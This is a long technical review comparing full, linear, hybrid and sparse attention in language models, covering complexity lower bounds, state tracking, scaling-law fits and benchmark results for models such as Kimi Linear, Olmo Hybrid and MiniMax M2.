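Computer scientists have also studied whether a faster algorithm could produce the same output as full attention, which would make a substitute unnecessary. Until October 2026, the evidence suggested that no algorithm could do this in truly subquadratic time, meaning in a number of steps proportional to $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$.

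Three results supported this view, all of which assumed that another problem is hard:

- **Exact and approximate attention:** Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, proved that attention takes quadratic time in the worst case, even if small errors are acceptable.
- **The size of the queries and keys:** Alman and Song (2023), in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, considered heads whose length grows like $\log n$. If the numbers in the queries, keys and values stay well below $\sqrt{\log n}$, an algorithm can approximate attention in almost linear time. If they can reach about $\sqrt{\log n}$, no truly subquadratic algorithm can.
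- **Any fast model:** Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, studied the task of finding the most similar pair among many documents. A transformer can do it, but no model that runs in truly subquadratic time can, whatever its design.

Alman and Song's result fits the evidence on recall. When the entries in the query and key matrices are small, all the attention scores are similar, and a simple polynomial can approximate the exponential. When the entries are larger, attention can concentrate on one token, and the approximation fails.

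These results assume the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). It concerns satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make every clause of a logical formula true. With $n$ variables, one can try all $2^n$ combinations. Under SETH, no algorithm is much faster than that for formulas with long enough clauses.

A problem called Orthogonal Vectors connects SETH to attention. The variables of a 40-variable formula can be split into two halves of 20, each with about a million possible settings. Each setting gets a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the setting already satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. Two settings, one from each half, together satisfy the whole formula exactly when their vectors have a dot product of zero. A fast way to find such a pair would solve satisfiability faster than SETH allows. Attention also takes the dot product of every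 query with every key, and with suitable inputs its output shows whether such a pair exists.

SETH is false because its weaker form, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* gave a computer-checked proof of this in October 2026. OpenAI independently proved a similar result for clauses of any fixed length, as *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) recounts. Mazor and Pass then found a more elementary, 18-page proof, according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

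The lower bounds for attention have therefore lost their original basis, but this doesn't mean anyone has found a faster algorithm for attention. SETH implies that Orthogonal Vectors takes quadratic time (*New and Improved Concrete Lower Bounds for Orthogonal Vectors*), but the converse doesn't hold. Orthogonal Vectors could still be hard even if SETH is false, and Alman and Yu's result needs only the weaker assumption that it is hard. That assumption now has less support, though. A second hypothesis had implied that a version with longer vectors is hard, and *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refuted that hypothesis too.

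Researchers are now looking for other foundations. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* derives the hardness of Orthogonal Vectors from a new hypothesis about a different family of formulas. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique and Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) argues for lower bounds that need no hypothesis but apply only to restricted kinds of computation.

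None of this makes attention faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

Even if the lower bounds hold, they are of little use for judging how well a trained model with linear or sparse attention predicts text. They concern worst-case inputs, while ordinary text rarely requires comparing every token with every other. They also allow large constant-factor savings, such as those of MiniMax Sparse Attention, which still takes quadratic time. KDA isn't designed to reproduce softmax attention, so a proof that softmax is hard to approximate doesn't limit how low KDA's loss can go. The counting argument about memory is more relevant to recall, and it doesn't depend on the hypotheses behind the lower bounds.

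### Tracking things that change

Recurrent layers are better than attention at tracking something that changes many times, which helps explain why their average loss can match full attention's despite weaker recall. Suppose a program assigns values to five variables, swaps them repeatedly and then prints the value of one. A recurrent layer can update its state after every swap. An attention layer processes all the swaps at once but has to combine them in the right order, and a transformer has only a fixed number of layers to do this.

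Merrill and colleagues describe this limit using two classes of problems. A transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can handle. Tracking swaps among five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, which allows the depth to grow slowly with the input. Most researchers believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If it is, no transformer of fixed depth can track such swaps in texts of every length.

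Some recurrent layers can't do this either. The original Mamba has the same limit as a transformer because its decay can only shrink each part of the state separately. The delta rule can mix different parts, but it must double its correction to swap two values. Suppose the state holds the values 10 and 20, and the layer applies the correction step with the key $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, a write strength of 1 and a new value of zero. This removes the difference between the two values and leaves 15 and 15. Doubling the correction reverses the difference and leaves 20 and 10.

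Olmo Hybrid uses this doubled correction, but the Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3-Next and the KDA layers in Kimi Linear do not. The change makes a large difference in small models. With it, Merrill and colleagues' linear model stayed almost perfect at every length tested in tests with five variables, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly. Without it, the linear model was correct only 22% of the time after 128 updates, compared with 20% for guessing.

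Some tasks need both abilities. For example, a program might swap several pointers and then use one to look up an entry in a long list. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet layers can solve this task at any length, but that neither kind of layer can alone if NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. In their experiments, the hybrid remained almost perfect as the task grew, while the models with only one kind of layer did not.

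The advantage also appears in trained language models. Li and Merrill gave Olmo 3, a transformer, and Olmo Hybrid short texts that linked two people or objects to different attributes. After up to 1,024 tokens of filler, they asked which person or object had a particular attribute. The hybrid stayed above chance at every distance, while the transformer fell below chance at some. When the task was to close a bracket opened earlier, the transformer had the lower loss at every distance.

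The theoretical limit matters less when a transformer can write out its work. If it records the value of each variable after every swap, it can look up the latest values and needs to apply only one swap at a time. This method takes more tokens and relies on recall, which full attention does best.

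## Hybrids that keep some full-attention layers

A hybrid model uses linear attention in most of its layers and softmax attention in the rest. The linear layers pass information along with little compute, and the softmax layers look up details that the linear layers' fixed-size state may have lost. The most common mix has three linear layers for each softmax layer. In controlled comparisons, hybrids had slightly lower loss than transformers and usually scored at least as well on benchmarks. The evidence on long chains of reasoning is less consistent.

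### What a 3:1 mix saves

A 3:1 hybrid with GPT-3's shape would have 72 linear-attention layers and 24 full-attention layers, and only the full-attention layers would need a key-value cache. The table compares this hybrid with a model that uses full attention in all 96 layers. The operation counts cover the whole model's processing of the last token, and the hybrid's memory includes the states of its linear-attention layers.

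| Tokens visible | Full attention, operations | Hybrid, operations | Full attention, memory | Hybrid, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 358 billion | 351 billion | 9.7 GB | 2.6 GB |
| 73,728 | 696 billion | 435 billion | 348 GB | 87 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 5.1 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 4.7 TB | 1.2 TB |
| 10,000,000 | 47.5 trillion | 12.1 trillion | 47 TB | 12 TB |

Memory use falls nearly fourfold even for short texts. The number of operations falls by just 2% at 2,048 tokens, and the reduction approaches fourfold only when attention dominates the computation.

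The hybrid's attention computation still grows with the square of the text's length, because each full-attention layer compares every token with every earlier one. Over a text of $n$ tokens, a model with $L$ full-attention layers of width $d$ takes about $2n^2dL$ operations for attention. The hybrid takes about $n^2dL/2$, plus a much smaller term that grows linearly. The hybrid can handle a text four times as long with the same cache memory, but only twice as long with the same attention computation. Limiting the full-attention layers to sliding windows would remove the quadratic growth, but then no layer could look up a distant token directly.

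Measured speeds fit this arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues found that Kimi Linear, their 3:1 hybrid of KDA and multi-head latent attention, processed prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens about as fast as a full-attention model, but was 2.3 times as fast at 512,000 tokens and 2.9 times as fast at a million. When generating text at a million tokens, it had up to 6 times the throughput, partly because of larger batches.

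How much a hybrid shrinks the cache also depends on the model it is compared with. In Olmo 3, the transformer that Merrill and colleagues used as a baseline, three quarters of the layers have sliding windows of 4,096 tokens. Replacing those layers with Gated DeltaNet shrinks the total cache by about 27% for a text of 32,768 tokens, but by only about 1% at a million tokens, because nearly all of the cache then belongs to the full-attention layers that both models keep. The main reason to choose linear layers over sliding windows would have to be better predictions.

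### How many softmax layers a hybrid needs

Developers have settled on different ratios of linear to full-attention layers. *MiniMax-01* (2025) describes a 456-billion-parameter hybrid with seven layers of Lightning Attention, a linear design with fixed decay, for each softmax layer. Zhang and colleagues tested several ratios and chose 3:1, as did Merrill and colleagues. In the table, the KDA models have about 650 million active parameters and equal training compute. The Gated DeltaNet models nominally have 1 billion parameters, and their score is the average loss on mathematics, code and question answering. Lower is better in both columns.

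| Linear layers per softmax layer | KDA, validation perplexity | Gated DeltaNet, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full attention) | 5.77 | 0.682 |
| 1 | 5.66 | 0.674 |
| 3 | 5.65 | 0.669 |
| 7 | 5.70 | 0.675 |
| 15 | 5.82 | |
| No softmax layers | | 0.677 |

A ratio of three linear layers per softmax layer works best in both columns, but it lowers the KDA model's loss by only about 0.002 compared with a 1:1 ratio. The main reason to prefer 3:1 is therefore that it takes less compute to run. With 15 linear layers per softmax layer, the KDA hybrid does worse than full attention.

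The results also depended on the test text. The 7:1 and 3:1 KDA hybrids both had a perplexity of 9.23 on their training data, and the 7:1 hybrid did worse only on validation text that differed from that data.

Results from these small models don't establish the best ratio for a very large one. Merrill and colleagues found that 7:1 was about as good as 3:1 in their smallest models and slightly worse at 1 billion parameters, which might mean that larger models need more attention. MiniMax found that shallow models needed substantially more softmax layers than deep ones to perform equally well, which suggests that larger models might need less, since they are usually deeper. Merrill and colleagues also matched models by number of layers and width instead of parameter count, which favored the hybrids by giving them more parameters. Their 3:1 hybrid with a nominal 760 million parameters had 948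 million.

The type of linear layer made more difference than the ratio. At 1 billion parameters, a 3:1 hybrid with Mamba-2 scored 0.698 bits per byte, worse than the transformer. The placement of the softmax layers had a smaller effect. Spreading them evenly gave 0.669, and grouping most of them in the middle gave 0.672. Merrill and colleagues suggest that even spacing lets every part of the network draw on the whole text.

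Developers can also search for the best positions for the full-attention layers. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (Scholak, 2025) describes how Nvidia did this for its Jet-Nemotron models, by training a network whose layers could each switch between full attention, sliding windows and linear alternatives, then searching for the best arrangement. A model with 3 full-attention, 7 sliding-window and 26 linear layers has about 30.5 billion possible arrangements. Nvidia applied the method to models of 2 and 4 billion parameters, so it is still unknown how few full-attention layers a much larger model would need.

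### Scaling curves for hybrids

MiniMax fitted the same kind of scaling law as Shen and colleagues over the same range of model sizes, with compute $C$ measured in petaflop-days.

| Design | Fitted loss | At $10^{20}$ operations | At $10^{22}$ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | $3.7087\,C^{-0.0798}$ | 3.67 | 2.54 |
| Lightning Attention | $3.5391\,C^{-0.0768}$ | 3.50 | 2.46 |
| 7:1 hybrid | $3.4797\,C^{-0.0763}$ | 3.44 | 2.42 |

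The curves for full attention and Lightning Attention match Shen and colleagues' curves for LLaMA and TNL, so only the hybrid's curve adds evidence. That curve has the same weaknesses as their study, including a single learning rate for every model.

Full attention needed about 2.2 times as much compute as the hybrid to reach the same loss at the lower end of the range, and 1.8 times as much at the upper end. Much of this difference arises because the hybrid performs fewer operations. By MiniMax's counts, a full-attention model takes 2.75 times as many operations as a hybrid of the same shape at a width of 512, but only 1.28 times as many at a width of 4,096.

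Zhang and colleagues used a stronger baseline. They trained five full-attention models with 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters, on 39 to 128 billion tokens, and tuned the training settings for each size. They then trained hybrids with the same settings, which if anything favored full attention. According to the fitted curves, full attention needs 1.16 times as much compute as the hybrid to reach the same loss. Scholak reports this figure as "1.16x better loss", but it refers to compute. At a slope of 0.05, the hybrid's reducible loss is about 0.7% lower for the same compute.

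Most of that advantage could again come from saved computation. At the training length of 4,096 tokens, attention adds roughly 20% to the other operations in these models, assuming heads of length 128. Removing three quarters of that attention would reduce total operations by a factor of about 1.13 to 1.15, before counting KDA's own operations. If the fitted compute includes attention, learning more from each token would explain little of the hybrid's advantage.

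Merrill and colleagues' fit with both exponents fixed at 0.22 also covers a purely linear model. It gives these constants for the Chinchilla formula, with 95% intervals in parentheses:

| Design | $E$ | $A$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.55 (1.52–1.58) | 66.6 (61.9–69.4) | 94.9 (89.3–101.4) |
| 3:1 hybrid | 1.58 (1.56–1.59) | 65.1 (62.8–67.3) | 83.7 (79.9–87.0) |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 1.61 (1.59–1.62) | 62.4 (60.5–64.8) | 90.8 (87.4–93.3) |

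With these constants, the predicted loss at 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens is 0.047 below the transformer's for the hybrid and 0.006 below it for the purely linear model. At Chinchilla's size and token count, the hybrid and the transformer are about level, while the purely linear model is 0.034 worse. Under this fit, keeping a quarter of the softmax layers avoids the purely linear model's deficit at large scale.

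The fit with all constants free gives a more favorable forecast for both. The table shows how many times as many tokens the transformer would need to reach a loss of 2.474 with the same number of parameters.

| Parameters | Transformer's tokens | Relative to hybrid | Relative to Gated DeltaNet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 777 billion | 1.32 (0.67–4.02) | 0.82 (0.45–2.50) |
| 3 billion | 90 billion | 1.57 (1.11–2.50) | 1.13 (0.77–1.63) |
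| 7 billion | 35 billion | 1.68 (0.91–3.47) | 1.30 (0.68–2.30) |
| 70 billion | 9 billion | 1.89 (0.71–5.81) | 1.70 (0.57–4.23) |

Only the hybrid's interval at 3 billion parameters excludes 1. In the last row, a 70-billion-parameter model reaches this loss after only 9 billion tokens, or about 0.13 per parameter, whereas Chinchilla's training used 20 per parameter. The estimated 1.89-fold saving therefore doesn't apply to a normal training run of that size.

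Merrill and colleagues attribute the hybrid's lower loss to its ability to solve more kinds of problems. In their model, predicting text requires many separate skills, some common and some rare. An architecture that can represent a skill exactly learns it from fewer examples, which lowers $B$ without changing the exponents. But one of their experiments doesn't fit this explanation. Gated DeltaNet needs a doubled correction to track swaps, yet at the 1-billion size, hybrids without the doubling had slightly lower loss than hybrids with it (0.667 vs. 0.669 bits per byte). They acknowledge that some other property of Gated DeltaNet may explain the gain.

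### The largest matched runs

The largest comparisons each cover two models or a small group of models trained on the same or nearly the same amount of data. The table's training compute figures are estimates based on six operations per active parameter per token.

| Study | Linear layer and ratio | Baseline | Model size | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | Lightning Attention, 7:1 | Full attention | 28 billion, 5 billion active | $3 \times 10^{22}$ |
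| Zhang and colleagues | KDA, 3:1 | Full attention | 48 billion, 3 billion active | $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Merrill and colleagues | Gated DeltaNet, 3:1 | Sliding windows in 3 of 4 layers | 7 billion | $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ |

MiniMax trained a hybrid and a full-attention model on 1 trillion tokens. The hybrid scored higher on six of eight benchmarks and averaged 37.1, compared with 36.0 for full attention. Its largest gain was 4.0 points on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning problems. It scored 1.3 points lower than full attention on a test of knowledge in Chinese and 0.3 points lower on school mathematics.

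Zhang and colleagues ran the most informative comparison with full attention. They trained three models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe: Kimi Linear, a full-attention model, and a hybrid that used Gated DeltaNet in place of KDA. Their long-context tests used texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 short-context tests | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
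| MMLU-Pro (difficult knowledge questions) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), after instruction tuning | 57.1 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), after instruction tuning | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.3 |
| Average of long-context tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Before instruction tuning, Kimi Linear beat full attention on 13 of the 14 short-context tests and tied on the other. After tuning, it did better on 10 of 12. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be. The models had the same number of parameters and the same training data, so Kimi Linear's advantage can't come from using saved computation to train a larger model or train on more data.

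Zhang and colleagues then trained Kimi Linear and the full-attention model further on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, using the same algorithm and settings for both. Kimi Linear's accuracy on the training problems rose faster, and the gap widened as training went on. Its accuracy also rose faster on two test sets, including AIME 2025. These results matter because reinforcement learning has a model write long solutions, where errors in a linear layer's state could accumulate.

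Training the pair of models in the Olmo study took far more compute, about four fifths as much as training GPT-3. The hybrid, trained on 6 trillion tokens, reached a loss of 2.14 after 5.5 trillion, compared with 2.17 for Olmo 3 after 5.9 trillion. After a further stage of training on selected data, the hybrid scored 0.8 to 3.6 points higher than Olmo 3 in all five groups of standard tests. These scores are weaker evidence about architecture than the gap in loss, because Merrill and colleagues had also doubled the batch size and changed the data selection for this stage.

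Merrill and colleagues present the result as strong evidence for hybrids over pure transformers. But Olmo 3 uses full attention in only a quarter of its layers and sliding windows in the rest, so the comparison is between linear layers and sliding windows. The small transformers in the scaling study appear to use full attention throughout, since the formula for their operation count includes attention over the whole text in every layer. The curve fitted to them still predicted Olmo 3's loss almost exactly, so the sliding windows probably raised its average loss very little, though they may have harmed its recall more.

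MiniMax found a large loss of recall with sliding windows. It compared Lightning Attention with sliding windows of 256 to 1,024 tokens in models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, all with full attention in every eighth layer. On a test of finding a fact in a long text, the sliding-window models scored between 26 and 58, and the Lightning hybrids scored 96 and 98. Olmo 3 has longer windows and twice the share of full-attention layers, so its loss of recall should be smaller.

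### Long texts and word order

Hybrids sometimes retrieve information better than full-attention models, which is surprising because linear layers are poor at recall. *MiniMax-01* attributes the advantage to greater capacity. It treats softmax attention as a recurrent layer that keeps only a running average of about $d$ numbers, while a Lightning layer's state has $d^2/h$. But a softmax layer rereads its whole cache for every token, so the size of its running average doesn't limit what it can retrieve.

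A better-supported explanation involves token order. Softmax attention by itself ignores the order of earlier tokens, so most transformers rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. On texts longer than those in training, the rotations produce combinations of angles that the model hasn't learned to handle. Linear layers process tokens in order and can pass on information about position, so the softmax layers in a hybrid can do without the rotation.

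Zhang and colleagues removed rotary position encoding from Kimi Linear's softmax layers. The resulting model averaged 54.5 on the long-context tests, compared with 52.2 for the full-attention model. A version that kept the encoding averaged 51.8, so the hybrid's advantage on long texts depended on removing it.

Removing the rotation also accounted for much of Olmo Hybrid's advantage over Olmo 3 on RULER, a set of artificial lookup and tracking tasks. On texts of 64,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored 70.9. The hybrid scored 76.9 when Merrill and colleagues adapted it to long texts with the method used for Olmo 3, and 85.0 when they removed the rotation instead. At 4,000 tokens, both versions of the hybrid scored about 3 points below Olmo 3.

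### MiniMax's account of weaker reasoning

MiniMax returned to full attention for its next model, M2, in October 2025. Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*. The earlier Lightning hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks of the time, such as MMLU, BBH and MATH, but at larger scale it had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks".

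A multi-hop task requires several lookups in sequence. To name the city where a person's employer has its headquarters, for example, a model must find the employer before looking up the city. If each step needs a separate softmax layer, a hybrid can do fewer lookups in sequence than a full-attention model. MiniMax's 456-billion-parameter hybrid uses softmax attention in only ten of its 80 layers. This explanation is plausible, but Sun doesn't describe an experiment that tests it.

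Sun's report deserves weight because it comes from a company that had built a very large hybrid and had good reason to want it to work. However, the report is hard to evaluate because it gives no scores, model sizes or task details. It also leaves open whether the design can keep up with full attention. Sun's team developed measurements for the weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them, but had not checked whether the match would hold at a still larger scale.

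The deficit may also be specific to that hybrid. Lightning Attention forgets at a fixed rate and can't correct individual entries, whereas KDA can forget selectively and correct individual entries. MiniMax's model also had half Kimi Linear's share of softmax layers. Changing only the linear layer can affect the outcome. In Zhang and colleagues' long-context tests, the Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 1.0 point below full attention, while Kimi Linear averaged 2.3 points above it.

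Sun notes that the benchmarks MiniMax first relied on have since become too easy to separate good models. Zhang and colleagues added harder ones, including AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, and found no general deficit in reasoning. But Sun's point applies to these benchmarks too, since a weakness can go unnoticed until someone designs a test that exposes it. Kimi Linear scored 1.7 points below full attention on Frames, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, and 1.1 points below on LongBench v2, which tests reasoning over long documents, though differences this small could be due to chance.

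Olmo Hybrid is a more specific reason for caution. Merrill and colleagues post-trained it in nearly the same way as Olmo 3. After the first stage, which taught the models to write out long solutions, the hybrid was 5.6 points ahead of Olmo 3 on MMLU but 2.4 points behind on AIME 2025. After the final stage, it was 4.5 points ahead on MMLU but 12.0 points behind on BBH and 10.2 points behind on AIME 2025.

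Merrill and colleagues suspect that the post-training data, which they hadn't adapted to the hybrid, was part of the problem. Numerical errors may also have contributed. The hybrid's scores dropped sharply unless the researchers turned off certain optimizations in the software that ran it, probably because small rounding errors build up as a linear layer repeatedly updates its state. When they stored the state with 32-bit numbers, they could turn one of those optimizations back on and get similar scores. The deficit could therefore come from the training recipe or the software instead of the architecture. Zhang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning result shows that a hybrid doesn't have to fall behind in this kind of reasoning.

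Model size is another limitation of the reply to MiniMax. Scholak, whose team also builds hybrids, points out that M2 has 230 billion parameters, about five times as many as Kimi Linear. If multi-hop deficits appear only in larger models, Zhang and colleagues' experiments would not have shown them.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot has since used the design in a far larger model, Kimi K3, from July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, and can take in a million tokens. According to SGLang, which develops software for running language models, 69 of its 93 layers use KDA and the other 24 use multi-head latent attention. SemiAnalysis reports that the configuration file places full attention in every fourth layer, starting with the fourth. That gives 23 full-attention layers by layer 92, so the remaining one is presumably layer 93, the last.

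Only about 26% of K3's layers need a key-value cache, so the cache is roughly a quarter the size it would be if every layer used multi-head latent attention. K3's computation still grows quadratically with the length of the text.

K3 was the strongest open-weight model by a clear margin in the ranking cited by *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. It uses linear attention in three quarters of its layers and has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3, yet it competes with the best models. This rules out the strongest version of the claim that linear attention fails at scale. Any harm from the linear layers must have been small enough for K3's other strengths to outweigh it.

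K3's performance doesn't show that the same model would have done no better with full attention. Neither does its training efficiency, which Moonshot puts at about 2.5 times that of its predecessor, K2, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Moonshot credits this gain to several changes together, according to *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works*. These include KDA, connections that let each layer choose which earlier layers to draw on, a sparser mixture of experts, and better data and training methods. If KDA contributed the factor of 1.16 that Zhang and colleagues measured in small models, and the gains multiply, the other changes contributed a factor of about 2.2.

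Isolating the effect of KDA would require training a second model with the same data, experts and training recipe but full attention in every layer. At K3's size, this would take at least as much compute as the original training run. The matched pairs with full-attention baselines, from MiniMax and from Zhang and colleagues, had 5 billion and 3 billion active parameters, respectively. K3 has more than 20 times as many.

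## Sparse attention tested in large models

Learned selection has come close to matching full attention in models with up to 744 billion parameters, but sliding windows made a model with 230 billion clearly worse at handling long texts. Most of these tests compare sparse and full attention at a single model size, so they can't show whether sparse attention falls behind as models grow. Two papers from 2026 compare several sizes, but only up to 14 billion parameters.

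### Sliding windows in MiniMax-M2

According to its technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), MiniMax also tested many mixtures of sliding-window and full attention before settling on full attention for M2. M2 has 230 billion parameters, of which 9.8 billion are active for each token. The company continued training the mixtures for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. It varied the share of windowed attention and the position encoding, and mixed the two kinds of attention both within and between layers. Every variant did worse than full attention at retrieval, multi-hop reasoning and learning from examples in the prompt. The table compares one variant with full attention before fine-tuning.

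| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| HELMET, learning from examples in the prompt | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| RULER, common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER, several lookups, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Translation from Kalamang into English | 60.0 | 45.0 |
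| Translation from English into Kalamang | 44.8 | 27.2 |

The questions in MMLU and MATH are short, so a model can answer them without attending to distant text. The tests where models did much worse depend on long prompts. In the common-words test, the model has to name the words that appear most often in a long list. In the translation test, it has to learn Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, from reference material in the prompt.

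After fine-tuning, the results were mixed. The two models tied at 86.7 on AIME 2025, a mathematics test. The windowed model scored 4.1 points higher on IFBench, which tests instruction following, and 2.6 points lower on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. The table shows results on agent tasks, in which the model takes many steps and uses tools.

| Agent test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
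|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 26.7 | 23.8 |
| BrowseComp-zh (web search in Chinese) | 32.8 | 28.7 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 53.4 | 51.5 |
| XBench-ds (web research) | 58.0 | 63.0 |
| τ²-Bench, retail customer service | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom customer service | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The windowed model did worse on five of the seven tests and averaged 2.1 points lower. The telecom test accounts for more than three quarters of that difference. Some of the other gaps amount to only a few questions. GAIA has 103 questions, so its 1.9-point gap is two questions. MiniMax concluded that windows lower scores mainly on tasks longer than 32,000 tokens and have little effect on shorter ones. The results before fine-tuning support this more clearly than the agent scores do.

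This is strong evidence against the particular mixtures that MiniMax tried, because the model was large and the training was long. But the published tables don't give the window size or the share of windowed layers behind these scores, so other researchers can't tell how severe the restriction was. The experiments also started from a model already trained with full attention, and they didn't test learned selection.

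### MiniMax Sparse Attention and its full-attention counterpart

A few weeks later, the same company reported a much better result for learned selection. Lai and colleagues compared two models that used MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA), one early-switch and one late-switch, with a model that used full attention throughout. All three had 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, and were trained on 3 trillion tokens of text, images and video. The loss curves of the early-switch and full-attention models nearly coincided throughout training.

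| Test | Full attention | MSA, early switch | MSA, late switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 8,000 tokens | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| RULER, 128,000 tokens | 72.0 | | 72.1 |
| HELMET, 128,000 tokens | 46.5 | | 45.9 |

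Across the 30 benchmarks in the main comparison, the early-switch model scored higher than full attention on 24 and lower on 6. The late-switch model scored higher on 14, lower on 15 and the same on one. The late-switch model's losses look more like ordinary variation between training runs than an effect of sparse attention. One would expect losses caused by sparse attention to grow with the length of the text, but on RULER the model scored 2.6 points below full attention at 8,000 tokens and 0.7 above it at 32,000.

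As with M2, researchers can learn little about selection from the scores on short questions, because an MSA layer selects everything in a text of up to 2,048 tokens and computes ordinary full attention. A good MMLU score shows that training with sparse attention didn't harm what the model learned. Researchers need longer texts to find out whether the indexer picks the right blocks.

At 128,000 tokens, each group of heads attends to only 1.6% of the text. Lai and colleagues tested this length after giving the late-switch model another 140 billion tokens of training on long texts. Its overall scores were close to full attention's, but they combine gains and losses:

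| Part of the test, 128,000 tokens | Full attention | MSA, late switch |
|---|---|---|
| HELMET, learning from examples | 70.4 | 72.8 |
| HELMET, ranking and using retrieved documents | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| RULER, finding several facts | 96.6 | 98.9 |
| RULER, common and frequent words | 46.4 | 45.0 |
| RULER, answering questions | 47.8 | 46.8 |
| RULER, following chains of variables | 97.8 | 96.8 |

MSA did better at finding isolated facts, where one or two blocks contain the answer, but slightly worse on most tasks that combine information from several places. Lai and colleagues acknowledge a remaining gap in long-context retrieval and suggest closing it with longer sparse training, more selected blocks or a better indexer. They didn't report results at 128,000 tokens for the early-switch model, which had done better on shorter texts.

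They also measured perplexity on records of agent tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the early-switch model had a perplexity of 1.278, compared with 1.275 for full attention. Perplexities this close to 1 correspond to very low losses, so even this small difference means a loss about 1% higher. On τ²-Bench, however, the same model's loss was about 4% lower than full attention's, and the late-switch model matched or beat full attention on all four sets of records, so the agent data don't point to a general deficit.

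### Why the two MiniMax tests differ

The obvious explanation is that MSA can select a distant block when its content is relevant, while a sliding window always excludes it. Lai and colleagues tested this in a pilot model with 10 billion parameters. They replaced the indexer with a fixed rule under which each token attended to as many tokens as in MSA, but always to the first block and the most recent tokens. The fixed rule gave higher perplexity on the agent records throughout training.

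Converting a finished model can't be the whole reason for M2's losses either, because the late-switch MSA model also started with full attention and kept most of its abilities. M2's windowed variants still had some access to distant text because they kept some full attention, whereas the MSA models used sparse attention in every layer. Choosing tokens by content in every layer seems to have worked better than using full attention in some places and fixed windows in others.

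Differences between the models make the contrast harder to interpret. M2 has twice as many parameters as the MSA models and trained on almost ten times as many tokens (29.2 trillion). A stronger model has more long-context ability to lose. M2 with full attention scored 90 on the common-words test at 128,000 tokens, while Lai and colleagues' full-attention model scored 46 on a combination of that test and a similar one. MiniMax also fine-tuned the M2 variants and ran them as agents. Lai and colleagues evaluated their models before fine-tuning and list agent use and reinforcement learning as next steps, so their tests could have missed a weakness that appears only when a model carries out a long task.

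### Native Sparse Attention

An earlier experiment with learned selection was even more favorable to sparse attention. Yuan and colleagues trained one model with Native Sparse Attention (NSA) and one with full attention, each with 27 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 270 billion tokens. The NSA model had a lower loss throughout training. It scored higher on seven of nine general benchmarks and averaged 45.6, compared with 44.3 for full attention. It scored 0.2 points lower on MMLU and 1.6 points lower on one of two programming tests.

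The models differed more on long texts. On a selection of tasks from LongBench, the NSA model averaged 46.9 and the full-attention model 43.7. The largest gain, 8.7 points, was on HotpotQA, a multi-hop task whose questions require combining facts from different documents. MiniMax's hybrids had done poorly on this kind of task. NSA did slightly worse than full attention at summarizing government reports.

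Yuan and colleagues also took the full-attention model and limited each query to a fixed number of tokens when it ran:

| Method | Trained with sparse attention | LongBench average |
|---|---|---|
| H2O | No | 30.3 |
| InfLLM | No | 38.3 |
| Quest | No | 39.2 |
| Exact selection of the highest-scoring tokens | No | 42.3 |
| Full attention | No | 43.7 |
| NSA | Yes | 46.9 |

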